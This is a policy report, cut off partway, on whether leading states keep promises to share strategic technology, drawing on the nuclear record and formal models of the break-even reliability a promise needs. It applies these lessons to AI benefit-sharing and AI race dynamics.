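# Do leading states keep their promises to share strategic technology? The record in nuclear, space, biotechnology and semiconductors, and what it means for AI

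## What counts as a promise to share technology, and how to tell whether it was kept

Since 1945, leading states have often promised to share strategic technologies, including nuclear reactors and fuel, satellites and rocket launches, vaccines, computer chips and, most recently, artificial intelligence. They may want allies or customers, hope that other countries will give up a weapons programme in exchange, or want a rival to slow down. The value of such an offer to the countries that accept it depends on whether the leading state delivers.

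Two nuclear cases ended differently. The American firm Combustion Engineering agreed to pass its reactor technology to South Korea. In the 1990s it built four reactors there with Korean companies, which took the lead on later projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* (2014). In 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union donate nuclear material to an international stockpile that other countries could draw on for civilian work. The United States abandoned the joint stockpile during the negotiations to set up the agency that would have run it, according to Davenport's *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* (2022).

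Neither example is clear-cut. The Korean deal came from a company, although American firms can export reactor technology only under an agreement between governments. Eisenhower's offer depended on the Soviet Union contributing too. Many promises have complications like these, so it helps to define the terms before judging whether a promise was kept.

### The basic terms

A *frontrunner state* is a state that leads in a technology and can decide whether others get it. A state can lose that power while its engineers remain very good. The US government was the only supplier of enriched uranium in the non-communist world until European plants opened in the late 1970s. The Congressional Research Service reported that by 2014 the United States had 7 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, all of it in a plant owned by a European consortium.

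A *sharing promise* is a public or written commitment by a frontrunner to give others a technology, its products, or the materials and know-how behind it. Private spoken assurances between diplomats do not count, and neither do ordinary sales made without a prior commitment.

*Technology transfer* means passing on the ability to make or run something, as opposed to selling or lending the finished product. The *Draft international code of conduct on the transfer of technology* (1985), which governments negotiated through UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, defines it as the transfer of "systematic knowledge for the manufacture of a product", for applying a process or for rendering a service, and excludes the mere sale or lease of goods. Governments agreed on this definition but never adopted the code. *Transfer of Technology* (2001), written by UNCTAD staff, adds that this knowledge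 includes the organisational capacity to turn inputs into a finished item, which is often the owner's real competitive advantage.

*Dual use* means having both civilian and military uses. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses many American exports, uses a slightly wider definition in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (Export Administration Regulations). It defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, warfare or weapons of mass destruction. Uranium enrichment is the standard example, because the same process yields low-enriched uranium for power reactors and highly enriched uranium for bombs.

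### Products, the means to make them, and money or training

Promises about nuclear fuel can also differ in what they offer. A leading state can promise the finished product, such as a set amount of low-enriched uranium for a customer's reactor. It can promise the means to make that product, such as an enrichment plant and the knowledge to build another. Or it can promise money or training, such as a share of a plant's profits or places for foreign engineers on its courses.

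Headlines about "access" or "partnership" tend to blur the difference between having a stake in a project and receiving its technology. Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran became co-owners of Eurodif, a uranium enrichment consortium with its plant in France, but France shared the enrichment technology with none of them. Russia's enrichment centre at Angarsk, which opened in 2007, gives its foreign partners a share of the profits but no sensitive technology, and they pledge not to develop enrichment at home.

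Some cases are borderline, such as a plant built as a "black box", where the supplier makes and installs the sensitive equipment and the recipient learns only how to operate it. The European consortium Urenco built its plant in New Mexico this way, and the staff of the American operating company could not look at the details of the centrifuges during assembly. A black-box plant counts as technology transfer because the recipient can run something it could not run before, but the recipient still cannot build a second one. Anyone scoring a promise therefore has to check whether the frontrunner promised the ability to run the technology or the ability to make it. Teaching a plant's future staff to operate it should be counted as part of providing the plant, while general scholarships and research visits should be counted as money.

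The means to make a technology are by far the hardest part to get, and the most basic reason is that the supplier cannot take them back. If a supplier falls out with its customer, it can stop next year's shipment of reactor fuel, but it cannot make the customer's engineers forget how a centrifuge works. A leading state that shares this know-how therefore gives up its leverage.

A state that shares technology may also be creating a competitor. American reactor firms licensed their designs abroad, and the licensees gradually took over most or all of the later work. Areva in France and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan became fully independent designers, and South Korea later sold reactors to the United Arab Emirates. Governments may also not own the technology they promise, since transnational corporations generate most of the world's advanced technology, according to UNCTAD.

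When the technology is dual use, security matters more than any of this. From the 1970s the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary club of exporting states, informally held back from selling enrichment and reprocessing technology (reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent fuel). The Congressional Research Service found that, as a result, no contractual transfers to additional states took place. In 2004 the United States proposed banning such transfers. Developing countries, including many with no plans to acquire the technology, strongly resisted, and in 2011 the group adopted a list of conditions instead. One condition is that any enrichment plant a member exports must be a "black box", which the recipient can run without access to the technology inside.

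Even a willing supplier may find it difficult to hand over know-how, because much of it is not written down. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists uranium, physicists and institutions capable of managing a very large construction project among the things a country needs to build a nuclear weapon, and a supplier cannot ship such institutions.

### Four outcomes and a counting rule

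Suppose a leading state promises to send a neighbour 100 tonnes of reactor fuel by 2030. If all 100 tonnes arrive by then, the promise is *kept*. It is *cut back* if only 60 tonnes arrive, if the full amount arrives in 2034, or if the full amount arrives on time but only after the neighbour accepts inspections that nobody mentioned at the signing. If nothing arrives, the promise is *broken*. If the leading state promised the fuel only in case the neighbour's usual seller cut it off, and the seller never did, the promise is *untested*.

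Holding a recipient to conditions in the original promise is not a breach, but any conditions the frontrunner adds later count against it. The category "cut back" is broad enough to include both 95 tonnes and five, so a tally of outcomes means little without the amounts.

The harder problem is deciding which promises to count. This report counts a promise only if it names a recipient, a quantity or a date, so that readers can tell if it was broken. This test is stricter than the nearest precedent, the University of Toronto's long-running scoring of the pledges that leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies make at their summits. The G7 Research Group's *Background on Compliance Assessments* defines a commitment as a "discrete, specific, publicly expressed" statement of intent on which the members collectively agreed. In the group's *G7/8 Commitment Data Sets, 1975-2006*, a commitment must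 be measurable but needs no target or timetable. Separating firm commitments from the rest of a communiqué takes enough judgement that the university's Global Governance Program maintains a *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) for the purpose.

The condition "so that it could fail" matters as much as the list before it. In its 2014 nuclear agreement with Vietnam, the United States pledged to support international markets to ensure Vietnam a reliable fuel supply. The pledge names a recipient, but it is hard to say what would count as breaking it. Permissions do not count as promises either. The United States must conclude a cooperation agreement with a country before any significant nuclear trade, and by 2014 it had such agreements with 25 countries. These agreements authorise transfers but do not guarantee any.

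Leaders probably attach numbers and dates mostly to things they already mean to do, and use vaguer language for the rest. If so, counting only the countable promises will overstate how often they keep their promises as a whole.

Scholars have counted kept and broken promises for much longer in research on military alliances, and their results suggest how much the method can affect the answer. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) estimated that states fulfil their alliance commitments about 75 per cent of the time. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, used updated data and alternative coding rules and put the figure at about two-thirds for alliances invoked by war. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, describes the rate in recent studies as low. The fall from three-quarters to two-thirds is modest, and part of it may come from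 the changes in data and coding rules rather than from how states behaved.

Alliances also show why untested promises need a separate category. An enemy is more likely to attack a country whose allies look unreliable, so the alliances tested in war may be less reliable than average, while the reliable ones deter attack and never enter the statistics. Similarly, a fuel guarantee could go unused because it is credible. Counting it as kept would give the state credit for a promise it never had to honour, but leaving it out could make the overall record look worse than it is.

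This report assesses broad treaty clauses separately. When well over a hundred governments undertake to cooperate as fully as possible, no single missing delivery can show that one of them broke its promise. Such a clause should be judged by how closely the general pattern of trade and assistance fits it.

### Safeguards, export controls and the treaty bargain

*Safeguards* are the inspections and accounting that check that shared nuclear material and equipment stay in peaceful use. They are the condition that suppliers most often attach to nuclear sharing. In 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada endorsed the spread of peaceful nuclear technology but said they would hold back certain knowledge until safeguards existed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna now carries out the checks. Its *Safeguards Overview* explains that under a standard "comprehensive" agreement,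 a state reports its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the reports with each plant's records, verify the stock, take samples, and install cameras and tamper-proof seals. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and checked more than 24,000 seals in 2025. Routine inspections reach only what the state has declared. After Iraq and North Korea had exposed this limit, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors wider access, usually at a day's notice. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, and 144 of them also had the supplement.

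An *export control* is a legal rule that bars the sale of a technology abroad or requires a license for it. Such rules can cover knowledge as well as hardware. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes an American system that restricts weapons, dual-use goods and dual-use technology under several statutes. Some controls follow lists that many governments share. American national security controls, for instance, are based on the common list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* (2021). Washington can impose others alone, for reasons such as regional stability or sanctions. Controls matter to promises because a government can use them to stop a private firm from delivering technology it wants to sell. A control already in force when the frontrunner made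 its promise is a condition the recipient could have known about. If a new control reduces or blocks the delivery, the promise is cut back or broken.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is the largest technology-sharing bargain between states. Its text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other parties agree not to acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work (Article III). In return, all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses (Article IV), and to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament (Article VI).

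The two sides of this bargain differ sharply under the counting rule. States without nuclear weapons had to begin negotiating their safeguards agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and to bring them into force within eighteen months of starting negotiations. The duties to share (Article IV) and to disarm (Article VI) have no recipient, quantity or deadline; the nearest thing to a deadline is the phrase "at an early date". Both are therefore broad clauses, and whether the nuclear powers have honoured them has been disputed for decades. Parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row, this time largely over Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

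### Why it is hard to show that a promise prevented an arms race

*Arms racing* means that states build up weapons, or the means to make them, in response to one another. It includes a country seeking its first bomb because a neighbour has one, and two established powers matching each other warhead for warhead. States have promised to share technology to curb both kinds of racing.

Records can usually show whether a frontrunner delivered what it promised. It is much harder to tell whether the promise prevented any racing, because nobody can see what would have happened without it. If a country accepts reactors and never builds a bomb, the reactors may have persuaded it, or it may never have wanted a bomb. Frontrunners also don't choose at random which countries receive offers. If they court the states they fear most, their promises will look less effective than they are, and if they favour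 friends who were never going to race, the promises will look more effective.

Other possible causes of restraint also tend to occur at the same time. Davenport notes that the superpowers' shared wish to stop the spread of nuclear weapons did much to strengthen safeguards, particularly after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A state that showed restraint in the following years might have been responding to better access to technology, tighter inspection, or fear caused by the crisis.

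Comparisons between similar states that did and did not receive technology can narrow the range of answers, as can archives that record why a government gave up a weapons programme, but such evidence seldom settles the question. Eisenhower hoped that his proposed joint stockpile would draw fissile material from the Soviet Union and so limit how many weapons it could build. The stockpile was never created and the Soviet arsenal grew enormously, but we cannot tell from this how large the arsenal would have become if both countries had contributed.

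## The case for sharing as a way to buy restraint

Eisenhower's strategic reason for wanting the joint stockpile remains one of the clearest arguments for a leading state to give away some of its technology. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a weapon about twenty times as powerful as its first bomb. American planners already worried about when Moscow would have enough bombs to destroy the hundred largest American cities in one attack. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of lecture notes from NuclearPolicy101, describes his reasoning. The United States had far more fissile material (the enriched uranium and plutonium that bombs need) and more plants to make it. If both countries contributed to a shared stockpile for civilian use, the United States could contribute its share and keep its lead, while the Soviet Union might never have enough bombs for such an attack.

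The plan also avoided the problem that had defeated the previous one. In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed international control of atomic energy with intrusive inspections, and the Soviet Union rejected it as a threat to its sovereignty. Contributions to a fund could start small, without an agreed system of worldwide inspection. If Moscow refused to take part, it would lose political goodwill in the poorer countries that stood to gain.

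In his speech to the United Nations (Eisenhower Library, *Atoms for Peace*, 1953), Eisenhower argued more generally that knowledge of the bomb would eventually spread to other countries, "possibly all others", and that even a vast superiority in weapons could not prevent the damage of a surprise attack. If he was right, secrecy was losing value every year, and the United States would do better to trade some of its knowledge while other countries still wanted it. The United States also had a competitive motive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*. The Soviet Union would soon be able to offer peaceful nuclear help itself, and American officials feared a propaganda defeat in the developing world. In 1954 the United States relaxed its secrecy law so that firms could export nuclear technology to countries that promised not to use it for weapons.

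Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, had doubts from the start. In September 1953 he advised, in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*, that the idea deserved study but that Washington knew too little about Soviet stockpiles for an agreement to be practical. He later warned that hydrogen bombs need only a fraction of the fissile material, so the fund would not delay the danger for long. The Manchester Guardian objected that the new agency would offer no new safeguard unless it had a monopoly of fissile material, according to the CIA's *Initial World Reaction to President Eisenhower's Address*. These are strong objections to the claim that the fund would have held down the Soviet arsenal, but much weaker ones to the wider idea that a leader can trade access for restraint.

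That wider idea owes more to the IAEA than to Eisenhower, whose officials cared much more about the Soviet arsenal than about new nuclear states. The agency, founded in 1957, both promotes nuclear technology and inspects it. Its help can also bring states closer to a bomb, but the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich argues in *Inspectors for Peace* (2022) that the double task was pivotal to the agency's legitimacy, acceptance and success. Some writers on AI have taken up the idea. In *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, Law and Ho (2023) consider what the agency's example can teach, and Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* treats shared benefits as something a leading state can exchange for other states' commitments.

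### How sharing could lead a state to hold back

Some states race mainly because they are afraid of losing. If the runner-up will end up with nothing, or at the winner's mercy, even a country with poor odds may decide to compete. If a country is guaranteed a share of the electricity, medicines or income even when it stands aside, it has less to fear from another's victory and less reason to spend heavily on preventing it.

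Formal models of technology races give this argument some support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard deciding whether to pause work on AI far beyond human ability. Each prefers a joint pause to racing ahead alone only if it expects a disaster caused by racing to be bad enough, and the more a state loses by coming second, the worse that disaster must be. A sharing arrangement that reduces this loss should therefore make both more willing to pause. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a laggard close behind a highly hostile rival will gamble on a risky technology, but under milder rivalry it waits until it has caught up. Sharing might reduce both the hostility and the loss, though a model cannot show that it would.

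Sharing technology can also persuade governments to accept inspection. Few governments want foreign inspectors in their plants. Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues (2024), in *Roundtable Review 15-24*, a discussion of Roehrlich's book, recount that developing countries criticised early safeguards as "great power imperialism" while industrial countries feared espionage. If a supplier makes inspection a condition of selling a reactor, the buyer must weigh its objections to inspectors against its desire for the reactor. In 1955 India's nuclear chief, Homi Bhabha, asked the United States for a power reactor without safeguards that he called "onerous". American officials replied that they would consider a sale only if India accepted the safeguards.

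The agency's growth fits this account. Its safeguards at first covered only what states received through the agency, and Davenport dates the first inspection to 1962. Broad inspection duties came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by then, in Roehrlich's view, the agency had to keep offering "tangible benefits" to hold states in the system. Its finances fit the account less well. Members' compulsory contributions pay for the inspections, but technical help depends on voluntary contributions, so its funding is less certain.

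The third mechanism works after delivery. A country that buys a reactor comes to depend on its supplier for fuel, spare parts and training. The supplier can cut it off if inspectors catch it cheating, and a government that expects this has a reason not to cheat. According to Davenport, the diplomats who designed the treaty's safeguards in the early 1970s believed that public exposure, the loss of technical cooperation and referral to the UN Security Council would together be enough to deter diversion. India's nuclear test in 1974 and the secret programmes in Iran, Iraq and North Korea showed that determined governments would accept the risk. Defenders of Atoms for Peace, as the American programme became known, point to other cases. The Arms Control Association article lists Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea as places where the controls that grew out of the programme detected and defeated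 military diversion, though it also lists Israel, India and Pakistan as countries that diverted American help.

Such ties work best when the leading state shares products and keeps the know-how. But if the leader can cut a tie to punish cheating, it can also cut it for any other reason. Justen notes that revocable benefits need more credibility than benefits the giver cannot take back.

Finally, sharing may make an unequal order seem legitimate. If a government gets nothing for giving up a weapon that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets others keep, it has to defend its choice at home as submission to the strong. If it gets reactors, isotopes for its hospitals and training for its scientists, it can defend the treaty as a bargain, and it may comply without threats and support action against states that break the treaty. Roehrlich argues that the agency's help to its members made non-proliferation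 "more than the interest of a superpower 'cartel'", a phrase the historian Toshihiro Higuchi highlights in the roundtable.

Reyes (2024), in *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*, reads the same history more critically. Reyes describes poorer states that joined for technical help and then found that it came with conditions, and sees the agency as designed to preserve the great powers' position. A supporter of the legitimacy argument could accept nearly all of this, since the argument predicts an unequal arrangement that most states put up with. In the roundtable, the historian Akira Kurosaki points out a bigger gap in the evidence: Roehrlich does not show whether the agency would have lost its standing if it had limited access to technology. Roehrlich replies that the question is mostly academic, because the agency's statute commits it to both tasks, and agrees that the book does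 not examine whether the agency stopped any state from getting the bomb. The book explains very well why the agency survived, but it does not establish whether sharing produced restraint.

### The recipient's choice in numbers

A small model shows how reliable a promise has to be before a trailing state should accept it. Suppose the state can either race or take the leader's offer. Racing costs *c* and wins a prize worth *V* with probability *p*, so on average it is worth *pV* − *c*. If the state accepts the offer and stands down, it gains *S* when the leader keeps the promise. When the leader breaks it, the state loses *B*, perhaps because it has closed laboratories that it must now reopen. Let *q* be the chance that the leader keeps the promise. Accepting is then worth *qS* − (1 − *q*)*B* on average, and the state does at least as well by accepting when

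*qS* − (1 − *q*)*B* ≥ *pV* − *c*

Moving the terms around gives

*q* ≥ (*pV* − *c* + *B*) / (*S* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the *break-even reliability*, the lowest chance of delivery at which accepting is as good as racing.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the trailing state has a 0.3 chance of winning it by racing, at a cost of 10. A share is worth 40 if the leader delivers it, and the trailing state loses 10 if the leader breaks the promise. Racing is worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Accepting the share is worth the same when the leader's reliability is (30 − 10 + 10) / (40 + 10) = 0.6, since 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 10 = 20. The trailing state should therefore refuse the share unless it expects the leader to deliver with a probability of at least 0.6, even though a delivered share is worth twice as much as racing.

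The next table shows how the threshold changes with the chance of winning and the size of the share, while the other numbers stay the same.

| Chance of winning the race (*p*) | Share worth 20 | Share worth 40 | Share worth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | no deal | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | no deal | 1.00 | 0.71 |

"No deal" means that even a promise sure to be kept is worth less than racing. With a share of 40, each extra 0.1 in the chance of winning raises the threshold by 0.2. A state far behind should therefore accept a fairly unreliable promise, while a close rival should want near-certainty. This is a problem for supporters of sharing, because leaders usually most want to buy restraint from close rivals.

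The threshold also depends on how much the recipient loses if the promise is broken. If that loss rises from 10 to 30, the threshold rises from 0.6 to about 0.71. If the recipient risks nothing by accepting, it falls to 0.5. This is why Justen suggests that rivals move in small, reversible steps. For example, a country might at first halt a programme without dismantling it.

The other mechanisms fit into the same formula. An inspection burden worth 8 cuts the net value of the share from 40 to 32 and raises the threshold to about 0.71. If the recipient sees the order as legitimate and so cares less about overturning it, the prize might be worth 80 instead of 100, which would lower the threshold to 0.48.

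The numbers are invented, so only their direction and rough proportions are meaningful. The studies of wartime alliances described earlier put reliability at between two-thirds and three-quarters. A technology promise that reliable would satisfy a state with a 0.3 chance of winning and a share worth 40, but not one with a 0.4 chance and the same share. The formula also assumes that governments care only about average outcomes. A government that fears being cheated more than it values the share would demand a higher *q*.

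### What the model leaves out

The model treats *q*, the probability that the leader delivers, as fixed, but the leader chooses whether to deliver. A larger share lowers the threshold for *q* but requires the leader to give up more, so the most generous offers may also be the least believable. Raising the share from 40 to 60 lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.43, which helps only if *q* does not fall below 0.43 when the leader has to give up more.

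The model also leaves out why a leader would make an offer at all. Eisenhower had a reason to offer his plan, since the United States could contribute without losing its superiority. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two states weighing a treaty on AI and finds that even a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race may gain by joining, given plausible values for the prize and the risk of catastrophe. If the leader still prefers to race, the laggard could offer it concessions, whereas supporters of sharing usually imagine the leader making them.

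Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model the incentives of both sides together. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The pact is self-enforcing, meaning that neither side gains by walking away. When the rewards of being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. The table above suggests why a small gap is a problem. With a large gap, the leader presumably has little reason to share discoveries in return for restraint from a state that was not going to catch up.

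Real races usually involve more than two states, and this weakens some of the mechanisms. A threat to cut off a customer means little if another supplier can step in, and in the 1950s and 1960s other suppliers applied looser controls than the Americans. A state may also show restraint towards the leader but still feel compelled to race a neighbour that has accepted no such deal. Countries also watch each other's deals, and Justen warns that a state that expects a reward for slowing down may speed up first to get a better deal. In the model, if a laggard raises its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.4, the leader must raise the share from 40 to about 57 to keep the threshold at 0.6.

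The most serious omission is a recipient that takes the share and races anyway. Suppose the leader always keeps its word. An honest recipient gets 40, while a secret racer gets 60, the same 40 plus the 20 that racing is worth. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, and the cheat then loses the whole share, cheating is worth 60 − 40*d*. Honesty is therefore the better choice only when inspectors catch more than half of cheats. Dual-use technology raises this threshold because the share can also improve the recipient's odds in the race. If it lifts the chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.4, inspectors have to catch more than three-quarters of cheats.

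### What supporters of sharing have to show

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, accepts that the system has failed to stop several countries from getting nuclear weapons, but calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have", according to The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*. He may well be right, but the case for sharing depends on a more specific claim, that leading states have kept their promises often enough to make restraint worthwhile for the states they were courting. This break-even reliability may be very high for close rivals. Critics doubt that a leader will keep sharing once its rival has stood down, and only the record of deliveries can answer them.

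The case for sharing also requires that recipients showed restraint after they got the technology, at least partly because they got it. India instead used a reactor supplied by Canada and heavy water supplied by the United States to make its 1974 nuclear explosive.

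## The case against relying on promises to share

Critics of sharing promises draw two lessons from India. Some point to its 1974 nuclear test, which relied on Canadian and American help, and conclude that sharing spreads the danger it is meant to contain. Others point to 1978, when the US Congress changed the terms on which India could buy reactor fuel under an existing agreement, and conclude that no country should give up its own programme because a leading state has promised to share.

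### Why a promise may not last

A *commitment problem* arises when people doubt a promise because the promiser will have the power, and perhaps a reason, to break it later. A government may sincerely intend to supply fuel for thirty years, but it cannot bind its successors, and no court can make a sovereign state deliver. Yet the recipient has to give up its own programme at the start.

Elections are the simplest reason promises to share fail. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a 2023 American order required companies building powerful AI models to share safety details with the government, and how the requirement disappeared after the next change of administration. Foreign recipients have even less protection than the domestic public because they have no vote. The recipient's government can also change. American and Iranian negotiators initialled a new nuclear agreement in July 1978,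 but work on it stopped after Iran's revolution, according to a GAO audit for the US Congress, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981).

A legislature can also change an old deal without cancelling it. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States sold enriched uranium for India's power station at Tarapur. The 1978 Act (*Public Law 95-242*) made further sales depend on safeguards at all of India's nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself. The State Department official Joseph Nye told Congress, in remarks later quoted by the US nuclear regulator (the NRC), that recipients had two years to comply. *Breach of an agreement*, an Indian editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, conceded that Washington had not formally broken its word but held that it had "in effect abrogated" the deal. Yet one of the Act's stated purposes was that the United States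 should "act reliably" as a supplier to countries with effective non-proliferation policies, though Congress kept the right to decide which policies were effective.

The Act also restricted exports to allies. Between 1958 and 1960 the United States had signed agreements with Euratom, the European atomic energy community, that gave it no general veto over reprocessing of the fuel it supplied. The Act barred exports without such a veto unless Euratom agreed within a month to renegotiate. Euratom refused, and American exports stopped until July 1978, when the Europeans agreed to "discuss" the matter. After an initial two-year exemption, the president had to decide every year whether to let the trade continue. GAO reported that foreign governments resented conditions they called "unilateral" and "retroactive", and that some prospective partners disliked signing agreements that a future American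 law could alter.

New security fears can have the same effect, even on recipients who did not cause them. After India's test, Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India. In 1977 it began withholding uranium from countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and from those without safeguards on all their facilities.

Governments can cut off access to AI quickly. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, and Anthropic disabled them for all users, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Two weeks later Washington allowed the company to supply some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Foreign customers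 had bought a service and held no promise of sharing, so the order broke no promise, but it still damaged confidence. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, argues that the brief shutoff increased Europe's appetite for AI sovereignty.

A careful government could guard against some of these events, for instance by writing promises into treaties. A growing lead is harder to guard against because it changes what the leader gains by breaking its word. Suppose the leader gives up 20 units of value by sharing and would lose 100 if it lost a renewed race. While the trailing state has a 0.3 chance of winning that race, the leader saves 20 by stopping deliveries but faces an expected loss of 30, so it keeps delivering. If the trailing state stands down for some years and its chance falls to 0.1, the expected loss falls to 10, and the leader does better by breaking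 the promise. The trailing state's own restraint has helped to bring this about, so a government that foresees this outcome will not stand down.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a closely related case, in which the United States promises not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They distinguish two problems. In the "power shift" problem, a penalty for breaking the promise that looks large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. In the "type shift" problem, the state's intentions change, because new people take office or because the same people want different things once dominance is within reach. Good evidence about what Washington wants now would not solve either problem.

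The usual ways of making a promise credible are weak here. A state that breaks its word normally damages its reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain. Other governments punish a cheat in later dealings, but a dominant state may no longer need those dealings. Generous gifts in advance don't reveal whether a leader is honest, because one that plans to cheat has at least as much reason to buy time with them. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states would do better to cooperate than to race towards superintelligence, but it also holds that no realistic commitment can change the payoffs when a state believes its survival is at stake.

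### Supply follows politics

Critics can also question leading states' motives for sharing. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Suppliers helped other countries in order to strengthen their allies, to build ties with the enemies of their enemies and, where the supplier was a democracy, to support fellow democracies. Fuhrmann found very little support for the rival explanation that suppliers were following non-proliferation norms.

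If that is right, a country's need for electricity is a weaker predictor of what it will receive than its place in another country's foreign policy. That place can change, and a promise made for strategic reasons probably won't last once those reasons are gone. American civilian nuclear help to Iran, one of the cases in Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance*, ran from 1957 to 1979, when the revolution turned an ally into an enemy.

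Some critics in poorer countries object to sharing even when the supplier keeps its word, because they see the recipient's need for fuel and spare parts as dependence. Supporters of sharing count the same need as a source of restraint. American officials were open about this dependence. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) quotes a 1974 government study that listed "dependence on external supply" among the ways commercial nuclear cooperation could preserve American influence over foreign programmes.

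According to GAO, Brazilians thought American policy reinforced the dominance of North over South, and West Germany's willingness to transfer technology helped a German firm win Brazil's reactor contract over an American one. Argentina, which also wanted to be self-sufficient, chose a heavy water plant from Switzerland and a reactor from West Germany. At the IAEA's general conference in 1987, Iran's delegate complained that the more developing countries fulfilled their treaty obligations, the less they benefited from nuclear energy, according to the IAEA's *Provisional Record of the Two Hundred and Ninety-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1988). Iran's complaint is weak evidence, since the country began a weapons programme during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. But many of the countries that resisted the ban on enrichment transfers proposed in 2004 had no plans for weapons.

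Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, apply this complaint to AI. They warn that "sharing" may mirror dependency, and that the United States and China may use it to win influence, much as they use foreign aid. Poorer countries would then have to choose a patron. Wiaterek and Snoeij do not reject sharing, but they want countries with bargaining power, such as India with its huge market, to negotiate for the means of building AI as well as access to it.

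### What defenders say about broken promises

The recipient can also threaten to start building again. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) models a state that could build nuclear weapons and a rival that wants to offer it concessions not to. If the rival stops its concessions, the first state switches to building. Both then lose the money and effort the deal had saved them, so the rival has a continuing reason to make concessions. The model has no end date, and neither side has to be trustworthy for the deal to hold.

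Spaniel's result covers only some states, however. If building is very expensive, a state won't build and so receives no offer. A state that fears a preventive attack also holds back. States receive concessions only when building would be worthwhile but not cheap. A country too weak to be seen as a threat should therefore expect little from this mechanism, which fits the complaints from poorer states fairly well.

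The worked example of the growing lead weakens this reply, because the threat to restart shrinks as the gap widens. Stafford and Trager argue that a leader should therefore share technology rather than only pay cash. Shared discoveries keep the trailing state able to resume racing if the leader cheats, so this bargain can work where a promise of payments would not be credible. I think this is the best answer to the commitment problem in principle, but it requires the leader to keep its rival capable of becoming dangerous.

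Patell and Guest add that real rivals are seldom certain that the leader will gain a decisive and lasting advantage. A government may doubt that a decisive lead is possible, or expect to catch up in time, and then a promise needs to hold only until the situation changes. They also suggest escrow, in which the leader deposits assets that it forfeits if it breaks its word. The deposit would have to be big enough to outweigh the gains from cheating, and governments have little experience with such arrangements.

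Supplier and recipient states have also tried to assure supply through institutions. The IAEA set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply, which Austria's delegate welcomed at the United Nations General Assembly in 1980. Seven years later, Iran's delegate noted that it had still not produced an acceptable system of assurances. Unreliability did not drive many customers away, though. American officials could not name to GAO any country that had given up on cooperation after seeing the 1978 conditions, although Israel declined to conclude an agreement "at this time". Countries will evidently buy from a supplier they distrust, but this does not mean that they would disarm in reliance on its promises.

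### When a kept promise spreads the danger

The other objection assumes instead that the leader keeps its promises. A civilian nuclear programme trains physicists and engineers whom a weapons programme would also need. Power reactors produce plutonium, and enrichment and reprocessing plants can supply bomb material. Each of these lowers the cost of a later weapons programme.

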